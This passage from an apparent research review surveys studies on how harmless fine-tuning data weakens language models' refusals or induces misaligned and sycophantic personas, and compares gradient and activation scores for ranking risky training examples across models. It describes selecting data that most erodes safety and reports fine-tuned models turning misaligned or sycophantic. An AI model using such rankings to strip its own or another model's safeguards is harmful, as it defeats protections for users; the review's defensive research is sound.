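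A model's sycophancy is also a weak predictor of its refusals. Training on sycophantic answers without steering made all three models sycophantic in at least 89% of cases, but their HarmBench rates ranged from 8% to 48%. Some of that range probably existed before training, but Tang and colleagues don't give the original models' rates.

### Personality changes after harmless training

Harmless data can change a model's apparent personality, but the change may need a lot of training. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on GSM8K, using six training objectives. It then gave the model questionnaires about the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and measured the probability the model gave to answers that fit each trait.

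With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the scores rose clearly only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training. Attack success also rose with the amount of training, so one might expect persona drift to predict it. Two of the other objectives suggest that the link is loose:

- **Inoculation prompting** adds explicit requests for bad behavior, such as a logical fallacy, to some of the training prompts. It produced about as much persona drift as ordinary fine-tuning. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that it nevertheless kept the model more resistant to attacks at larger amounts of training.
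- **KL regularization** penalizes the model for moving away from its original output probabilities. It produced no significant persona drift, but its ASR, averaged over all attacks and amounts of training, was 11.5%, the highest of the six objectives.

These results are uncertain because the paper's averages conflict with its description of them. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that KL regularization limited the growth in vulnerability, but the averages for KL regularization and inoculation prompting (10.1%) were both higher than the 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The questionnaires also can't show whether the model shifted along an evil vector, because they record which answers it prefers, not how its activations move.

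Training on warm conversations can weaken refusals. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four models with LoRA on 1,431 examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about people's feelings. They measured the cosine similarity between a warmth direction and a compliance direction in each model before fine-tuning. The table compares this similarity with the share of 300 harmful requests that the models answered without a refusal phrase.

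| Model | Cosine of warmth and compliance | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 59.7% | 88.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.05 | 36.7% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 94.3% | 89.7% |

In the three models whose refusals weakened, the directions for warmth and compliance were almost perpendicular, so a shift toward warmth wouldn't by itself have moved the models toward compliance. Something else about the conversations, such as their format, may have weakened the refusals.

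Cheung and Yang built the compliance direction for every model from harmful requests that Llama had answered and ones it had refused. The other models may have refused different requests, so the direction may not represent their compliance. This concern is serious because the cosine was high in Llama, the only model whose responses supplied the labels. Cheung and Yang call the analysis exploratory. Counting refusal phrases may also miss refusals that are worded warmly.

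In another experiment, they rewrote the users' messages to sound blunter and more skeptical but left the assistant's responses unchanged. Models trained on these conversations kept much more of their safety. The same response can therefore reduce safety by different amounts depending on the prompt. A projection score can reflect this difference only through the prompt's effect on the response's activations.

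### LoRA and full fine-tuning can move a model in opposite directions

The training method can determine whether a model moves toward or away from a persona. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with LoRA and once by training all the weights. They also used 6,000 secure solutions to the same coding tasks as harmless data.

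A misalignment direction *P* was extracted from misaligned and aligned answers, in the same way as a persona vector. The model's drift Δ is its mean activation after training minus its mean before, on the same texts. The cosine between Δ and *P* is positive if training moved the model toward the misaligned persona and negative if it moved the model away.

With insecure code, the cosine was +0.11 for LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Misaligned answers were also more common after LoRA (3.4%) than after full fine-tuning (0.3%). Raising the LoRA rank from 1 to 64 lowered the cosine from +0.17 to +0.05 and the share of misaligned answers from 10.4% to 1.3%.

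Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank correction has too little capacity to encode insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses a persona the model already has. The result may not hold widely. Smaller Qwen2.5 models showed little misalignment from insecure code at any LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned.

Training on secure code, the most relevant case for benign fine-tuning, produced almost no shift along the misalignment direction with LoRA and a small shift away from misalignment with full fine-tuning. But every fine-tuned version of the chat model, regardless of code or method, drifted mainly back toward the pretrained model, with cosines of about 0.75 to 0.80 with that direction. Harmless training can therefore undo some of the effects of chat training without moving a model toward misalignment.

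A drift toward the pretrained model might also weaken refusals, but Drake and Eberstadt didn't measure refusals. They trained on plain text without chat-format markers, which could have caused some of the drift.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples destroyed most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, but LoRA on the same examples did no damage. For the misaligned persona, LoRA was the more damaging method. The models, data and learning rates all differed, so this doesn't prove that the choice of method affects the two outcomes in opposite ways. To find out, researchers would need to measure both outcomes after training the same model on the same data.

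Neither family of scores would have predicted the reversal in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment. A projection score uses only the original model and the data, so it is the same for both methods. A gradient score can use LoRA's own parameters, but this changes less than one might expect. LoRA normally starts with *B* = 0 and a random *A*. If *G* is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the gradient for *B* is then *GA*<sup>⊤</sup> and the gradient for *A* is zero. For two examples with full gradients *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub>, the inner product becomes

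$$\langle G_1A^\top,\, G_2A^\top\rangle = \operatorname{tr}(G_1^\top G_2\,A^\top A)$$

Averaged over the random choices of *A*, this is proportional to the ordinary inner product ⟨*G*<sub>1</sub>, *G*<sub>2</sub>⟩. So a gradient score should usually have the same sign for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. A consistent difference would have to come from later training steps or the optimizer.

### Gradients and the misaligned persona

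*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites Drake and Eberstadt's work and provides stronger causal evidence, although only for LoRA. Nadaf extracted a set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning, then removed them from the activations throughout training on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning that advice as well as from generalizing to other topics.

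Nadaf also tested a gradient forecast, which multiplies the first training step by the gradient of a margin, the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. Across test questions, the forecast had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the later change in the margin. This is evidence that it can predict which questions a given dataset will affect most, but not which dataset will do the most damage.

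The forecast failed when used to compare datasets. The first step on ordinary chat had a cosine of 0.0233 with the margin's gradient, compared with 0.0192 for insecure code, so the harmless data looked more dangerous. Insecure code with mismatched prompts and answers scored higher still, at 0.0316. The gradients seem to share a large component that has little to do with harm, as with He and colleagues' single-anchor scores.

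### Which directions should predict refusal loss

These measurements suggest that a compliance vector would predict refusal loss better than an evil or sycophancy vector. Benign fine-tuning moved Llama-3-8B toward compliance, and steering toward a compliant persona removed refusals in two models. By contrast, fine-tuning on harmless code with LoRA hardly moved Qwen2.5-32B toward a misaligned persona, and very sycophantic models differed widely in how often they refused. An evil or sycophancy vector should therefore miss much of the refusal loss caused by data such as Alpaca, though it may still predict changes in its own trait. A hallucination vector might predict refusal loss better, because it strongly affected refusals in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

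The choice of layer is less certain. Zhang and colleagues compute their score at layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers, while Guo and colleagues place the main change at the end of the network. If Guo and colleagues are right, a gradient score limited to the last few layers should predict refusal loss about as well as one that uses every layer. Reddy and colleagues' score uses only the last four blocks, but they chose that number using mathematics problems. Comparing early, middle and late layers on the same harmless data would test this directly.

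The evidence on the compliance direction still lacks an intervention on a model that harmless training has already made less safe. Researchers could take a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, reset its activations along the compliance direction to their values before fine-tuning, and count its refusals. They could then repeat this with evil, sycophancy and random directions. If only the compliance direction restored refusals, its shift would be a cause of the safety loss and not just a sign of it. A partial recovery would be harder to interpret, because in Nadaf's experiment removing the persona directions during training prevented all the misalignment, but removing them afterward eliminated only 36% of it.

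## Whether a score computed on one model holds for another

Gradients and activations are specific to a model. Llama-3-8B's activation vectors have 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5-7B's have 3,584, so a persona vector from one can't be applied to the other. The ranking of the training examples can still carry over. A developer could rank a dataset with a small open model and use the ranking to filter the data for a larger one. Customers who fine-tune a proprietary model through its developer's service would have no other option, because they can't see its gradients or activations.

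### Examples selected with Llama-2

He et al. trained three other models on the 100 Alpaca examples they had selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives average ASR on AdvBench over five runs, with GPT-3.5 as judge and standard deviations in parentheses.

| Model trained | Random examples | Top 100 by two-anchor score | Top 100 by hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (made the selection) | 13.0% (8.6) | 66.5% (5.5) | 71.0% (2.0) |
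| Llama-2-13B | 28.8% (8.5) | 61.8% (4.0) | 71.8% (3.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.9% (3.4) | 43.3% (11.3) | 57.0% (9.5) |
| Gemma-7B | 34.2% (8.0) | 48.8% (7.5) | 49.3% (5.1) |

The selected examples did more damage than random ones in every model, but the difference was much smaller outside the Llama-2 family. For the two-anchor score, the difference was 53.5 percentage points in Llama-2-7B, 33.0 in Llama-2-13B, 17.4 in Llama-3-8B and 14.6 in Gemma-7B. The Gemma runs used a lower learning rate, which may have limited the damage.

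Examples selected by gradient similarity didn't transfer better than those selected by hidden-state similarity. On Alpaca, the hidden-state selection did at least as much damage as the gradient selection in all three new models. On Dolly, He and colleagues tested only one new model, Llama-2-13B, and the two selections gave nearly equal rates (64.3% for gradients and 63.1% for hidden states). The hidden-state selection did twice as much damage there as in the smaller model used to select it.

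He et al. didn't select examples with the new models' own gradients, so we can't tell how much less accurate a ranking computed on another model is. They also didn't train the new models on low-ranked examples, which matter most to a developer looking for safe data.

The selection may have transferred because of its format. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, Llama-2-7B's ASR after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. If lists weaken refusals in many models, examples chosen for one model would harm the others even if the models' gradients had little else in common. Format probably isn't the whole explanation, because training on 100 random requests for lists gave an ASR of only 39.4%, well below the two-anchor selection. Training Gemma on the random list requests and on the two-anchor selection would show whether the rest of the effect transfers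 too.

Transfer may also depend on the training method. Springer and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA and found that such examples did no more damage than random ones.

### A small model scoring data for larger ones

Reddy and colleagues computed the scores for SafeTulu with Qwen3-0.6B and used the filtered data to train models from three families. Under both attacks, the attack success rate fell most for Qwen3-1.7B, which is in the same family as the scoring model. This is only weak evidence that a ranking works better within a family, because it comes from one Qwen model and the models started with different rates.

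Their experiment on insecure code tested another kind of transfer, in which they computed all the gradients with one model but took the harmful reference answers from another. With the fine-tuned Mistral model's gradients, replacing its own harmful answers with Qwen's lowered the AUC for separating insecure from secure code only slightly, from 0.865 to 0.832. With the fine-tuned Qwen model's gradients, using Mistral's answers lowered it from 0.604 to 0.247. At 0.247, the secure example scores higher in about three of every four pairs of one secure and one insecure example, so a filter that removed high-scoring examples would mostly delete secure code.

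The AUC also varied with model size. Among Qwen2.5-Coder models that hadn't been trained on insecure code, it rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. The smallest model, about the size of the one that scored Tulu 3, did no better than chance. A small model may therefore be good enough for filtering ordinary instruction data but not for predicting emergent misalignment.

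Paulo and colleagues used rankings from other models as well as each model's own, a comparison missing from the SafeTulu experiments. They trained 11 Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on bad automotive, career or educational advice and ranked the examples by gradient cosine similarity. On the automotive data, the Spearman correlation between two models' rankings was between 0.3 and 0.6 for most pairs. On the other two datasets, some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance differences between runs explain only part of the disagreement between models.

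For each ranking, they then compared the misalignment left after deleting the most influential fifth of the data with the misalignment left after deleting the least influential fifth. A larger gap means a better ranking. When they retrained OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each model's own ranking generally gave a larger gap than rankings from other models. Rankings from models in the same family had no clear advantage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ranking from Qwen2.5-14B gave only half the gap of the smaller model's own ranking.

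These results are compatible with SafeTulu's success. A ranking computed on another model can help and still be worse than one computed on the model being trained. Reddy and colleagues didn't compare the two, since they tested three of their four models only with rankings from another model and the fourth with a ranking from a smaller relative. The data also differed. Rankings from different models may match on which kinds of example in a varied dataset are riskier, but differ on which of 6,000 pieces of bad career advice is worst. Repeating the SafeTulu experiment with Llama-3.1-8B's own gradients would show how much better they work than the small Qwen model's.

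### Averaging the scores of three models

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) designed a projection score specifically for transfer. Their paper, *DataShield: Uncovering Risky Fine-Tuning Data Across LLMs Through Consensus Subspace Alignment*, shares its short name with Zhang and colleagues' method but describes a different one. Zhang and colleagues project onto a single compliance direction in the model they are going to train. Wu and colleagues use several directions in each of three other models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their method works like this:

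1. In each scoring model, run a layer search like LARF's, but keep the top three layers instead of one.
2. Have the model read 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. Join the last-token activations from the three layers into one vector.
3. For the harmful answers, find the 16 perpendicular directions that capture the most of these vectors' squared length. Do the same for the refusals.
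4. For each training example, calculate what share of its activation's squared length lies in the harmful directions, and subtract the share that lies in the safe ones.
5. Average the results from the three models.

If *h* is the example's activation in model *k*, and the columns of *U*<sub>harm</sub> and *U*<sub>safe</sub> are the two sets of directions, the score in step 4 is

$$s_k(z) = \frac{\lVert U_{\text{harm}}^{\top} h\rVert^2 - \lVert U_{\text{safe}}^{\top} h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

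Each model has its own subspace, and only the scores are combined, even though Wu and colleagues call this "consensus subspace alignment". Squaring discards the sign, so an activation and its exact opposite get the same score.

Wu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring fifth of Alpaca or Dolly, then used LoRA to train four models that had not been used in the scoring. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI after training on Dolly, as judged by GPT-4o. For the two-anchor score and LARF, the first figure uses another model's ranking and the second uses the trained model's own.

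| Model trained | Nothing deleted | Random fifth | Two-anchor | LARF | Three-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 64.5% | 61.8% | 38.6 / 21.5% | 28.1 / 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 27.2% | 25.2 / 19.2% | 19.3 / 15.3% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 55.1% | 42.3% | 29.1 / 18.5% | 24.6 / 16.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.2% | 22.7% | 12.2 / 19.8% | 18.1 / 17.2% | 5.5% |

The three-model score gave the lowest rate for every model, even compared with rankings computed on the trained model itself, although the margin for Phi-3-medium was only one point. For the two older scores, rankings computed on a different model also did better than random deletion. With HarmBench included, the model's own ranking worked better than the one from another model in 13 of 16 comparisons, and all three exceptions involved Gemma-3-12B.

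The filter also lowered ASR in much larger models. After training on the filtered Dolly data, ASR on HEx-PHI was 9.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 19.3% after random deletion, and 32.7% for Llama-3-70B, compared with 52.1%. The filter also worked under full fine-tuning, reducing ASR from 33.1% to 6.8% for Gemma-3-12B on Dolly, for example. Scoring Dolly took 64 minutes, while computing the two-anchor score on Gemma-2-27B took more than eight hours.

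Several of the numbers Wu and colleagues report are suspiciously regular. They tested four older filtering methods with Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B as the scoring model, and the ASR was between 2.5 and 3.5 points higher with Mistral in all 32 comparisons. Filtering with the three-model score lowered a measure of general usefulness by 0.4 or 0.5 points in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Separate training runs would rarely differ by such constant amounts, so other researchers should replicate these results before developers rely on them.

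It is also unclear why the method works. To show the value of using 16 directions, Wu and colleagues compared their method with a version based on mean activations. All six results for that version are identical to those for LARF with a borrowed ranking, so they apparently reused LARF's results. If they did, any difference between the two versions may also come from using three scoring models instead of one.

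On average, two scoring models' top-ranked fifths shared about 68% of their examples on Alpaca and 59% on Dolly, compared with 20% by chance. Wu and colleagues describe this overlap as low, based on average Jaccard indices (the number of shared examples divided by the number in at least one set) of 0.51 and 0.42, but it shows more agreement than they suggest. Over the whole datasets, the rank correlations were only 0.08 and 0.22. The models therefore agree well enough for a filter that deletes the top fifth, but not for choosing the safest examples.

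The examples suggest that much of this agreement concerns style. The high-scoring Dolly answers shown by Wu and colleagues include a numbered list of quotations and a list of signs that a partner is cheating. In two of the three low-scoring answers, the writer poses as a computer model and says it has no dreams or opinions, which resembles a refusal. Any chat model can probably tell these styles apart.

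A second version of the method keeps every example but excludes the riskiest fifth of response segments from the training loss. It measures risk by how much the score rises from one token to the next, because activations also carry information about earlier text. The average attack success rate was about the same as with deletion (14.9% against 15.1%). In a list of an investment firm's partners, this version masked several surnames, which don't seem to threaten safety.

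### Persona vectors at different stages of training

Persona vectors transfer more easily between stages of one model's training, because the activations have the same coordinates throughout. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working vectors after 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model. How quickly a vector formed depended on the trait. The evil vector reached nearly its full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector had barely formed by the end of pretraining. The same general pattern appeared in Apertus-8B.

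Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering toward evil or sycophancy with the vectors had less effect after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. If training data affects the model similarly, the same projection score could predict a larger trait shift at one stage than at another. A developer might then be able to reuse the ranking of training data but not the cut-off score. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested only steering, though, and did not rank training data.

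### Predicting how far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a pattern shared between models in what happens after training. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared there and in other domains. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture. If *p*<sub>in</sub> is the share of answers that show the trait in the training domain and *p*<sub>out</sub> is the share in another domain, then approximately

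$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5 for medicine and some other domain. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice in the other domain 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the rate in the other domain would rise to 50%.

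For each pair of domains, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Sycophancy was easier to predict because it spread almost completely, with similar rates inside and outside the training domain. Unsafe advice had clear exceptions. After training on extreme-sports advice, the slope β for medical questions was only 0.16 in OLMo-3-7B but between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four models.

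Changing the learning rate, weight decay or LoRA rank mostly moved a model along the same line, but training only some of the layers changed the line's slope. Training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 between medical and do-it-yourself advice, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Unsafe behavior therefore spread less for the same amount of learning when training was limited to the last three layers.

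This method needs the trait rate of a model that has already been trained, so it could complement a gradient or projection score but can't replace one. A developer could filter the data with a score, train the model, measure the trait in one domain and use the line to estimate it in others. But Mukherjee and colleagues used deliberately bad answers and measured traits. With harmless data, there may be no unsafe behavior in the training domain to base an estimate on. A similar test for refusal loss would check whether different models share a line relating ASR on one benchmark to ASR on another.

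### Which models researchers have tested

The table lists the main scores from the studies discussed so far. The last column shows whether anyone used one model's ranking to choose data for another.

| Score | Models trained | Training | Outcome | Ranking transferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-anchor gradient score | Llama 1B–13B, Qwen 1.7B–8B, Gemma 7B–27B, Phi-3-medium, OLMo-2-1B | Full, LoRA | Refusal loss | Yes |
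| GradSafe | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | Refusal loss | No |
| SafeTulu's gradient score | Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 1B and 8B, OLMo-2-1B | Supervised fine-tuning | Harmful answers under attack | Yes |
| Paulo and colleagues' gradient cosine | Qwen 1.5B–14B, Llama 1B–8B, OLMo-3-7B | LoRA | Emergent misalignment | Yes |
| LARF | Llama 7B–8B, Qwen 4B–8B, Gemma 12B and 27B, Phi-3-medium | LoRA | Refusal loss | Yes |
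| Compliance-shift score | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | Refusal loss | No |
| Wu and colleagues' three-model score | Qwen 4B–72B, Gemma 12B and 27B, Phi-3-medium, Llama-3-70B | LoRA, full | Refusal loss | Yes |
| Projection onto evil or sycophancy vectors | Qwen 7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | Trait shift | No |
| Goodfire's activation score | OLMo-2-7B | DPO | Harmful answers | No |

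The tests of evil and sycophancy vectors cover only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, used them to predict trait shifts in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Kowal and colleagues later used models of the same sizes. Only one score in the table was tested on models above 27 billion parameters, and only one was tested with preference training.

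None of these tests used a large proprietary model. Qi et al. showed in 2023 that harmless data could weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but they didn't score the data. He et al. used only open models whose versions without safety training were already public, so that their method wouldn't create new risks.

Researchers could test whether the scores hold for a proprietary model without access to its weights. They could rank Alpaca's examples with several open models, submit the highest-ranked, lowest-ranked and random examples as separate datasets to a commercial fine-tuning service, and compare how often the resulting models refuse harmful requests. Any protections in the service would affect the results, but they would also affect customers' models.
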